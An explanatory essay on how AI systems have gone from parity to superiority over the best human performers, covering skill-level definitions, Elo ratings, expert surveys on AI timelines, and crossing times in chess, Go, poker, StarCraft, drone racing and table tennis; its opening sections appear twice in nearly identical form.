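# When AI Passes the Best Human Performers: From Parity to Superiority, and What It Means for Skilled Work

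## What does it mean for AI to surpass the best humans at a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things for which people use their intelligence, such as playing a board game, reading an X-ray or proving a theorem. The field dates from the 1950s, and for most of its history its programs did these things worse than a competent person or couldn't do them at all. In some activities, programs have since caught up with ordinary practitioners and then improved until no living person could match them. Chess is the standard example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's programs are much stronger.

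Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) remarked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems that reach human level at a task have often gone on to exceed even the most talented people. This is ambiguous, because "human level" could mean the level of an ordinary person or of a world champion, and "exceed" could mean winning more often than not, never losing, or doing almost as well for a thousandth of the price.

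### Tasks, jobs and levels of human skill

A task is a piece of work whose result can be judged, such as a game, a diagnosis or a month-end account. A job is a bundle of tasks. An accountant closes the books, but also chases the client who has not sent the receipts and explains an awkward figure to the board. A system might close books better than any accountant and still be useless for the rest. Brundage and colleagues noted that AI already had economic uses even though it could not automate most aspects of people's jobs. Nearly all the evidence that AI has passed the best people concerns tasks, so a claim about a whole profession needs further argument.

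People also differ in ability, so "better than humans" has to specify which humans. The lowest level is the average person, who has no training in the task. Next is the skilled generalist, who is educated and capable but not a specialist. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses this level, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". Above that are the domain expert, who does the task for a living, and the top performer, who is one of the few best people in the world at it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, similarly distinguishes AI at the average human level, at expert level, and beyond even the top human expert.

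A committee of experts can do better than any one of its members, because the members correct one another's mistakes. Suppose three doctors each judge 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. A program that is right 85% of the time would therefore beat each doctor but lose to their majority vote. Real doctors tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so the gain is usually smaller, and a committee of ordinary experts may still do worse than one outstanding individual.

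*Position*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), sets numerical thresholds for a similar scale. It calls a system "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" only if it outperforms everybody. The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing, for instance, compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. Without that restriction, the percentiles would overstate the ability of almost any specialised program. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so a program that reads X-rays as well as the world's worst radiologist already beats 99% of humanity.

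Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue as Exceptional and Stockfish, a present-day chess program, as Superhuman, though they call these ratings approximate. The labels seem right to me only if winning one match against the champion isn't enough to show that a program is superhuman. Deep Blue was estimated to be about as strong as the best human players, and a player of that strength will sometimes win a match.

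## What does it mean for AI to surpass the best humans at a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people use intelligence for, such as playing a board game, reading an X-ray or proving a theorem. The field dates from the 1950s, and for most of its history its programs did these things worse than a competent person, or not at all. In some activities, programs have since matched ordinary practitioners and then improved until they were better than any living person. In chess, the standard example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's programs are much stronger.

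Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that systems which reach human level at a task have often gone on to exceed even the most talented people. This claim is ambiguous, because "human level" could mean the level of an ordinary person or of a world champion, and "exceed" could mean winning more often than not, never losing, or doing almost as well for a thousandth of the price.

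### Tasks, jobs and levels of human skill

A task is a piece of work whose result can be judged, such as a game, a diagnosis or a month-end account. A job is made up of many tasks. An accountant closes the books, but also chases clients for missing receipts and explains awkward figures to the board. A system might close books better than any accountant and still be useless for the rest of the job. Brundage and colleagues noted that AI was already finding economic uses although it could not automate most aspects of people's jobs. So even if AI has surpassed the best people at a task, it takes further argument to draw conclusions about their profession.

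People also differ in skill, so a claim that AI is "better than humans" has to specify which humans. The lowest level is the average person, who has no training in the task. Next is the skilled generalist, who is educated and capable but not a specialist. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses this level when it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the range of a human mind, as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". Above the generalist are the domain expert, who does the task for a living, and the top performer, who is one of the few best people in the world at it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, similarly separates AI at the average human level, AI at expert level, and AI beyond the top human expert.

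A committee of experts can perform better than any one of its members, because they correct one another's mistakes. If three doctors each judge 80% of cases correctly and make mistakes independently, a majority of them is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. A program that is right 85% of the time therefore beats each doctor but loses to the three of them voting. Real doctors tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so the gain is usually smaller, and a committee of ordinary experts may still do worse than one outstanding individual.

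In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a similar scale using percentiles. They call a system "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" only if it outperforms everybody. The percentiles count only adults who have the skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with fluent, literate people. Without that restriction, almost any specialised program would get a misleadingly high rating. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so a program that reads X-rays only as well as the worst radiologist already outperforms 99% of all people.

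Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue at Exceptional and Stockfish, a present-day chess program, at Superhuman, though they call such placements approximate. Deep Blue's lower grade is consistent with its win over the world champion, because its estimated strength was only about that of the best human players, and a player that strong wins some matches against a champion and loses others.

### Parity, superiority and four conditions

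An AI system is at parity with a group of people when its performance on a stated measure is indistinguishable from theirs. It is superior to the group when it does measurably better, and superhuman when it does better than the best people anyone has measured. A claim of parity or superiority means little unless the person making it states which people, measure, and conditions it covers, and whether it is about average or worst-case performance.

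The choice of people matters even among experts. In 2017, CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists it was compared with. It had passed the typical radiologist in that small group, but not the best. Even if it had beaten all four, that would not have shown how it compared with the best radiologist in the world, who was probably not among them. The measured performance of such a group is the human baseline, and recruiting a good group is difficult in itself.

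In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines grandmasters grading chess programs by the quality of their moves. The grades would have ranked the programs correctly for decades. They would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters play are not always the moves that win, and ten years later every program would have been better than its graders. Manheim adds that even by playing against a program, a grandmaster could not necessarily tell whether it was a little stronger or enormously stronger. Chess programs can still be ranked by playing each other, because checkmate needs no judge. Legal briefs and treatment plans have no equivalent of checkmate, so judges might even give a system lower grades for being better than they are.

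The conditions of a comparison include time, tools and stakes. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared should have tools, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. For judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, the right comparison is a driver with modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace. The machine's conditions matter too. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images. Stakes can raise or lower human performance. A volunteer answering test questions for a small fee may try less hard than a surgeon operating on a patient, but may also be less nervous.

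A system's average performance can differ from its worst-case performance. An informal forum post, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, sorts systems into four stages, and the useful distinction is between a system that outperforms people on normal versions of a task and one that still does so when people look for its weaknesses. A program can be superhuman on normal versions for years and still lose to a patient opponent who has found a trick. Average performance is the right measure for sorting mail but not for landing aircraft, where a system with fewer errors than any pilot could still be the worse choice if its rare errors were of a kind that no pilot makes.

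### Rated contests and the Elo formula

Competitive games give the cleanest comparisons, because the measure is winning. The usual tool is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. The prediction takes the form of an expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing:

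expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

For equal players the exponent is 0, 10^0 is 1, and the expected score is 1/2. For a player rated 200 points below the opponent, the exponent is 0.5. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.16, the weaker player's expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24 points a game, and the stronger player's is 0.76. At a gap of 400 points the exponent is 1, so the weaker player expects 1/11, or 0.09, and the stronger 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two expected scores by ten. Because a draw counts as half a point, a score of 0.76 could come from 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

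The International Chess Federation calculates official ratings from tables, and an old handbook page, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives the formula as a close approximation to them. The current tables in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023) also list 0.76 for a gap of about 200, but 0.92 for a gap of about 400. The tables and the formula differ slightly because Elo built his tables on the bell curve, whereas the formula uses a logistic curve, which has fatter tails. The difference hardly matters until the gap is very large, and beyond 735 points the official table gives the stronger player a score of 1.0.

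The highest rating any person has reached in classical chess is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen achieved in 2014 and again in 2019. In 2026 Stockfish is rated about 3650 on the main list of CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists), a team of testers who play chess programs against each other. Under the formula, that 768-point gap means Carlsen at his peak would be expected to score about 1.2 points in a hundred games, or roughly two draws and 98 losses.

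This calculation calls for caution because Carlsen's rating comes from games against people, Stockfish's comes from games against programs, and almost no games connect the two pools. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every human rating, or to every engine rating, would leave predictions within each group unchanged but alter the prediction for Carlsen against Stockfish. FIDE itself calls its scale "an arbitrary one". The result also depends on which engine list is used. On the same testers' list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103, which would give Carlsen an expected score of less than one point in a thousand games. The stated margin of error is 12 points either way, from a pool of 808,907 games between 562 programs, but it applies only to Stockfish's rating relative to other programs,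 not to people.

Human and engine ratings also come from games with different time limits. A classical game involving a player rated 2400 or higher counts towards a FIDE rating only if each side has at least two hours, assuming 60 moves. Games on the main engine list allow 15 minutes for 40 moves, adjusted to the speed of a particular desktop processor (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*).

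AI is clearly better than the best humans at chess, even though the size of its lead is uncertain. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against an earlier version of Stockfish. He had help from another program in two games and an extra pawn in the other two, while Stockfish played without its opening library or its tables of solved endgames. Stockfish won each pair of games 1.5 to 0.5. Four games is a small sample, but the handicaps all favoured Nakamura.

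The formula is more reliable within a single pool, and it shows how far the 99th percentile lies from the top. In July 2015 the FIDE list had 10,385 active players rated 2200 or higher. The top 1% was about 104 players, the lowest of whom was rated between 2600 and 2700. That player could expect to score between 0.19 and 0.29 points a game against Carlsen, who was then rated 2853. A program of the same strength as that player would count as Exceptional among strong players on the DeepMind ladder, but it would lose heavily to the champion.

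### What a win-or-tie rate of 50% means

Much professional work has no winner, so researchers ask judges to compare the AI's work with a human expert's. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the expert's. A rate of 50% does not by itself show that the AI has caught up with the best members of the profession.

Suppose 100 lawyers are ranked by skill, and the more skilled competitor always wins when two pieces of work are compared. An AI that is better than the lower 50 and worse than the upper 50 would win half its comparisons with randomly drawn lawyers, which is parity with a typical lawyer. It would still lose every comparison with the best lawyer. In this idealised profession, an AI could win 99% of its comparisons by beating everyone except the best lawyer.

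In the opposite case, the lawyers would all be equally good and the judges' verdicts would be effectively random. An AI as good as any of the lawyers would also score 50%, and it would match the best because none was better than the others. Distinguishing these cases requires results broken down by expert or a direct comparison with the top performers, because the rate is the same in both.

A win-or-tie rate of 50% is a fair sign of parity with the typical expert when ties are rare, but it overstates the AI's performance when they are common. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the AI wins 20, ties 30 and loses 50. Its win-or-tie rate is 50%, but if a tie counts as half a win, as in chess, its score is 0.35, which corresponds to an Elo rating about 110 points below its opponents'.

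### Whether the word "superhuman" is too vague

The word "superhuman" is imprecise because it reduces several dimensions to a yes or a no. *Keep the Future Human* lists generality, quality and speed among the ways in which a system may outperform people, and cost is another. A system can lead on one of these and trail on another. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which paid online workers average about 64%, but it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times at a cost of about $3,000, compared with about $5 for a person. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, so AI no longer trails people on cost in this test. Chess programs are stronger than any grandmaster, but they would need retraining to cope with many altered versions of the rules that a grandmaster could pick up in minutes.

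Toner, a policy researcher, makes a similar complaint about AGI. Because AI abilities are "highly jagged", she expects that there may be long gaps between the dates when AI meets different definitions of AGI. If abilities rose smoothly from the level of a schoolchild to that of a doctoral graduate, AI would meet all the definitions at about the same time, and their differences would hardly matter. Some serious people announced AGI in 2025 and again in early 2026, while others put it a decade or more away.

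The worry is a good reason to distrust the word on its own, but a much weaker reason to give up the comparison, since "better than every human player, in classical chess, over a long match" is specific enough that someone could show it to be false. Such a claim is also narrower than it sounds, and most of the trouble comes from interpreting it too broadly.

### Exposure, automation and displacement

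Claims that AI outperforms the best humans at a task often turn into claims about its effect on work, and three terms help distinguish the steps between them. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do a task or speed it up. Automation is the use of a machine to do a task in place of a person. Displacement is the loss of work or pay by people whose tasks machines have taken over.

Morris and colleagues similarly separate capability from deployment, defining AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They note that a system may be capable of economically important work and still not do it for legal, ethical or social reasons. In chess, for example, engines can find better moves than any grandmaster, so the task is fully exposed to AI, yet two people still compete for the world championship.

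## What did the 2018 report claim, and on what grounds?

The report by Brundage and colleagues was about security. It began with a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017, where specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counter-terrorism discussed how people might misuse AI. The report came out a year later. Its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge and other universities, think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), and OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped to found Anthropic.

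Brundage and colleagues asked how an individual or organisation might use AI to undermine someone else's security, with technology that already existed in the laboratory or might plausibly exist within five years. They excluded indirect threats such as mass unemployment, which they called real and urgent but beyond the document's scope. Anyone who cites the report on the future of accountants or surgeons therefore has to supply the economic argument. They discussed AI that exceeds human ability because an attacker who has it can do things that no number of human accomplices could. For example, no team of people could realistically choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm.

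### Four claims about what AI can do

The 2018 report claimed that, in principle, any task that humans or other animals use their intelligence to perform could be a target for innovation. A proof that some task requires thinking that no machine could do would refute this claim, but decades of failure at the task would not, since researchers could still be aiming at it. The usual argument for the claim is that brains are physical systems, so at least one kind of physical system can already do the task. Even if the claim is true, it gives no date or probability for success, and researchers could aim at a task without ever succeeding.

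They also held that AI performed well on only a relatively small portion of the tasks humans can do, but that this portion had grown steadily even before the rapid progress of the 2010s. A long period without growth would count against this claim. The portion is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all human tasks, and driving could count as one task or as fifty. Brundage and colleagues gave no figure, and they acknowledged that researchers had not tracked performance comprehensively across fields. The closest figure from that time comes from a poll in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could already feasibly automate. The median answer was 21.5%, and respondents expected 40% within five years and 60% within ten. These are opinions about feasibility, so they support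 the idea of a growing share but don't show that it grew.

The report's most relevant claim for skilled work is that AI, after reaching human level, has often gone on to beat the most talented people. Brundage and colleagues generalized from past cases such as chess. Because they wrote "often", a single task at which AI stalled at human level would not refute them. Testing the claim would require listing every task at which AI had reached human level and counting how often it passed the best people within a stated period. Brundage and colleagues made no such count, and a fair one would be hard to make because newspapers report victories over champions but not programs that stay as good as an average clerk for twenty years.

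Finally, Brundage and colleagues argued that for many tasks there appears to be no principled reason why the human performance we now observe should be the highest achievable, even where the best results have been stable for a long time. They knew of no barrier, but they did not show that none exists. Human records may be stable because of limits on memory or on how much a person can practise in a lifetime, which machines do not share. The claim would fail for any task where the best people are already close to the best possible score. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child never loses, and no machine can improve on that. Some researchers think that skilled people are also near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. Brundage and colleagues allowed for such cases by writing "many other tasks" rather than all of them.

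Most of the arguments above show only that AI might pass the best tax lawyers. Tax law could be a target, and nobody knows of a barrier just above the best lawyers. AI does a growing share of tasks well, which makes it more likely to reach the level of a competent tax lawyer at some point. Only the record of AI overtaking experts bears on whether it would keep improving after that, and in 2018 the clearest cases in that record were games.

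### Image recognition, and two cautions

The report's main chart showed results on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition programs. In about five years, the share of images that the best program labelled correctly rose from roughly 70% to 98%, passing the human benchmark of 95%.

This is a weaker example than chess of AI passing the most talented people. The human figure comes from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 of the test images himself and got about 5% of them wrong. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses, and the 1,000 possible labels included more than a hundred breeds of dog. The program therefore outperformed one diligent person at an unusual labelling task. A panel of dog breeders, botanists and birdwatchers might have done better than he did.

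Brundage and colleagues did not expect rapid progress on every task, since much of robotics had changed far less over the same decade. They also noted that researchers often study a task because it is tractable, which makes rapid progress on the most studied tasks less significant than it first seems. If researchers picked the 50 most promising tasks out of 1,000 and AI reached human level at 40 of them, we would learn very little about the other 950. The same caution applies to generalizing from chess, because the tasks at which AI reached human level first may also be the ones at which it was easiest to go further.

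They listed four signs that a task is promising for AI:

- A perfect mathematical model or simulation of the task exists. In chess, a program can play millions of games against itself without a board.
- Signals of progress arrive quickly, like the running score in a video game. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must make many correct moves before scoring, was notoriously difficult for this reason.
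- There are abundant data on people doing the task successfully, as there are for translation.
- The task can be solved without a broad understanding of the world, or "common sense".

They joined these signs with "or", so a task could look promising if it showed just one. The sign about common sense is a poorer guide in 2026 than it was in 2018. By learning from enormous amounts of human writing, large language models have gained much of the common sense that earlier programs lacked, and they now handle many tasks that call for general knowledge.

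### Skilled labour as a bottleneck

Phishing is an attempt to get information or money from people with a message that looks trustworthy. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person. This requires choosing a worthwhile target, researching that person's friends and colleagues, and writing something that one of them might have sent. Brundage and colleagues used spear phishing to show how a shortage of skilled labour limits the number of attacks. Attackers had to choose between sending a few well-made messages and sending many crude ones, which can be profitable even if very few succeed.

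Automation could let an AI system do more damage than a skilled attacker even if its messages are less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker sends ten tailored messages a day and one in ten works, which makes one victim a day. An AI system that sends 10,000 messages a day, but whose messages are half as effective, would find 500 victims a day.

The example therefore depends on the system being efficient and scalable, and doesn't require AI to be better than the best con artist. Brundage and colleagues call a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies allow it to do the task many more times. They added that an attacker with such a system might not need to speak the target's language. The same reasoning applies to lawful work, although they did not pursue it there,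 so a cheap system can change a market for skilled labour while it is still worse than the best practitioners.

The 2018 report said that hacking software might eventually outperform people as well, "though perhaps not for some time". In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that these systems were quickly getting better at carrying out cyber tasks on their own.

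### What AI researchers expected

For the long term, Brundage and colleagues relied on a survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They wrote that nearly all the respondents expected AI to reach and then exceed human performance at all the tasks surveyed, and that most thought this more likely than not within fifty years. Two of the survey's five authors, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, also contributed to the 2018 report.

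The 2018 report drew on a survey sent in May and June 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 responded. Respondents were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition does not specify which workers, so one respondent could have had ordinary employees in mind and another the best in the world.

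Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a complete curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. An average like this does not show what most respondents believe. If three people put the chance of an event by 2061 at 10%, 45% and 95%, their average is 50%, although two of them think it probably won't have happened by then. The method also affects the dates, and Adamczewski (2024) pointed out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

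Some respondents answered a different question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. On average, they put the probability at 50% only after 122 years. The passage in the 2018 report gives the forecast for tasks, though the forecast for occupations is more relevant to what happens to professions.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since repeated the survey three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below for that round come from a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

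| Year of survey | Researchers | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for all tasks hardly changed in the first six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reported a separate survey from late 2019 in which the date was also 2060, for machines that could do all or almost all the tasks humans can. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by December 2024.

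One reason to distrust such forecasts is that people may always place the event about the same number of years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a "moving horizon" in which forecasters put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the prediction, though the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. The surveys by Grace and her colleagues do not fit that pattern well. The 50% date for all tasks was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The last two figures fall within that 15-to-25-year range, so the next round will be a better test.

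The 2024 respondents expected machines to be able to do every job 56 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the gap was wider in every earlier round. This gap is harder to explain. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues could not account for the difference. They noted that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about all jobs followed several about particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver. The respondents may also have been thinking about whether employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Whatever the cause, the surveys do not give a reliable date for the automation of professions.

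Smaller differences in wording also changed the answers. In 2023, respondents asked for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by given years put it 34 years away. Forecasts differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made little difference.

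Forecasts for particular tasks did not change in the same way as the forecast for all tasks. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the rounds, researchers gave later dates for 15 in the newer surveys than in 2016. This may be partly because the survey kept tasks that AI could arguably already do, and respondents who thought it couldn't had to choose a future date. The 2016 respondents were too pessimistic about at least one task: they expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was already writing creditable ones in early 2023.

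Grace and colleagues defended asking experts by arguing that progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that an average of many forecasts usually beats the forecast of a random individual. The second argument is weaker if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In 2016 the response rate was 21%, and the researchers found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. In the 2024 round the rate was 10%, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws its names from. Those answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect anything AI systems have done since.

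Survey respondents also estimated the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything after it could do every task better than human workers. The median estimate for this happening within two years was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For within thirty years, it was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the two later surveys.

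## How long did AI take to go from beginner to champion in games and contests?

Games provide the best evidence of how quickly AI moves through the human range, because players have ratings and publish their match results. Crossing time is how long AI takes to go from one level of human performance at a task to a higher one. Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts (2020) estimated crossing times for several games. They looked for the first program that played as well as a human beginner and the first that played better than the best person, using ratings where they existed and match results elsewhere. They relied heavily on Wikipedia and old graphs, so the early dates are the least certain.

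### Chess, draughts and Go

AI took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion in chess, from 1957 to 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The starting date comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which puts a 1957 program at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, without giving a source. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above the 2851 of Kasparov, the highest-rated person. Human and engine ratings come from almost separate pools, so the true end date could be some years earlier or later.

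Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years before that, in May 1997. It won 3.5 to 2.5 under tournament conditions, with two wins, one loss and three draws. If Kasparov had won one of the two games he lost, he would have won the match by the same score, so AI Impacts did not treat the match as proof that Deep Blue was the stronger player. If the match is counted as proof, the crossing time is 40 years.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best people. AI Impacts gives about 11 years from superhuman play to the best level at the time of writing, but its own figures suggest a longer period. In July 2020, 14 years after Rybka, the top program on the Swedish rating list stood at 3558 and was still gaining points.

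*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years for AI to go from beginner to champion in draughts. Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television in 1956, and in 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. In 1994 Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without ever having won a match against him. Chinook was probably close to Tinsley's strength, but the result does not show that it was better.

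Machines have also reached the limit of play in draughts. In 2007 Chinook's developers proved that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller, 2007) reported that their program was unbeatable. A program could still get better at beating weaker players, because a move that guarantees a draw is not always the one most likely to lead an opponent into a mistake.

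Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The first program dates from 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987, although the 1987 date is an estimate based on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, four games to one. In May 2017 a stronger version won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Grace takes 2017 as the year Go programs became superhuman.

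Three games are too few to show that AlphaGo was better than Ke Jie, so Grace added an indirect argument. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version that had learned only by playing against itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke Jie had faced. Under the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 360 points, so the new version would beat Ke Jie more than half the time if the old one could beat him more than 11% of the time. This assumes that an advantage over another program carries over to people, but 11% is a low requirement for a program that had just beaten him three times in a row.

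### Poker and video games

In poker, players cannot see their opponents' cards, so a program has to bluff and cope with bluffing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent study of five activities, follows programs for Texas hold 'em, the most popular form of the game. In limit hold 'em, where bet sizes are fixed, Loki played better than the average person in 1997. Cepheus was unbeatable in the two-player version by 2015, 18 years later.

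No-limit hold 'em is harder because players can bet any amount they have. In 2015, four professionals finished ahead of the program Claudico, though by too little to rule out luck. In 2017, its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin. Both programs played one opponent at a time. Pluribus, built by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, won at a table of six in 2019. In its main test, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.) This is fair evidence that Pluribus was the better player, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Poker also has no ranking that would identify the world's best player, so the result shows at most that Pluribus was better than strong professionals.

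AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, did not reach the level of the best human players. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) puts the time from beginner to high professional level at about 21 years, ending in December 2018, when AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Komincz had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the summary table's label for this period, "beginner to superhuman", overstates the result. The starting date is also questionable because it is the 1998 release of the original StarCraft, whereas AlphaStar played the 2010 sequel.

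Many observers thought AlphaStar had beaten Komincz through speed. It could control its units faster and more accurately than any person, although DeepMind said it acted at about human speed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found this complaint mostly correct but the comparison harder than it looked. In 2019 a version under tighter limits played on the game's European servers, where it reached grandmaster level and placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The very best of the roughly 135 players in that group were still better than AlphaStar.

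In July 2021 Sony's program Gran Turismo Sophy raced as a team of four cars against four of the best players of Gran Turismo, a PlayStation car-racing game, and lost 86–70 on points. In October it won the rematch 104–52. Sophy received the positions of the cars and the track directly from the game, while its opponents had to watch a screen.

### Racing, table tennis and running

In a physical contest, an AI must also cope with imperfect sensors and with crashes that it cannot undo by restarting. Drone-racing pilots steer through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Swift, an AI system from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races. Its developers published the result in 2023. The races took place on a track in the developers' laboratory, where external cameras were available to help train the system.

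In 2025 MonoRace, an AI drone from Delft University of Technology, beat the other autonomous drones at a competition in Abu Dhabi, on a course that its developers did not control. It then beat three former world champions in knockout races, according to Techno-Science's *At 100 km/h, an autonomous FPV drone beats human champions*. The drone carried one camera, a motion sensor and a small computer. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that it flew two laps of 11 gates in 16.56 seconds.

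A human pilot won the next contest there, in January 2026. MinChan Kim, the reigning world champion, beat the drone of an Abu Dhabi team, TII Racing, 5–4 in a best-of-nine final, winning the last race after the drone hit a gate. The organiser, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL, 2026), also published lap times for autonomous drones flying alone. TII's best was 12.03 seconds, 0.8 seconds faster than the Delft laboratory's, so Kim beat the fastest autonomous drone of the season. The best drones and the best pilots now seem to be about equal, with the drones more likely to lose by crashing.

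Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, improved quickly between its first official matches and its latest ones. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players, who had trained for more than ten years but did not make a living from the sport, and lost both its matches against professionals. Licensed umpires officiated under the international federation's rules, according to Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*.

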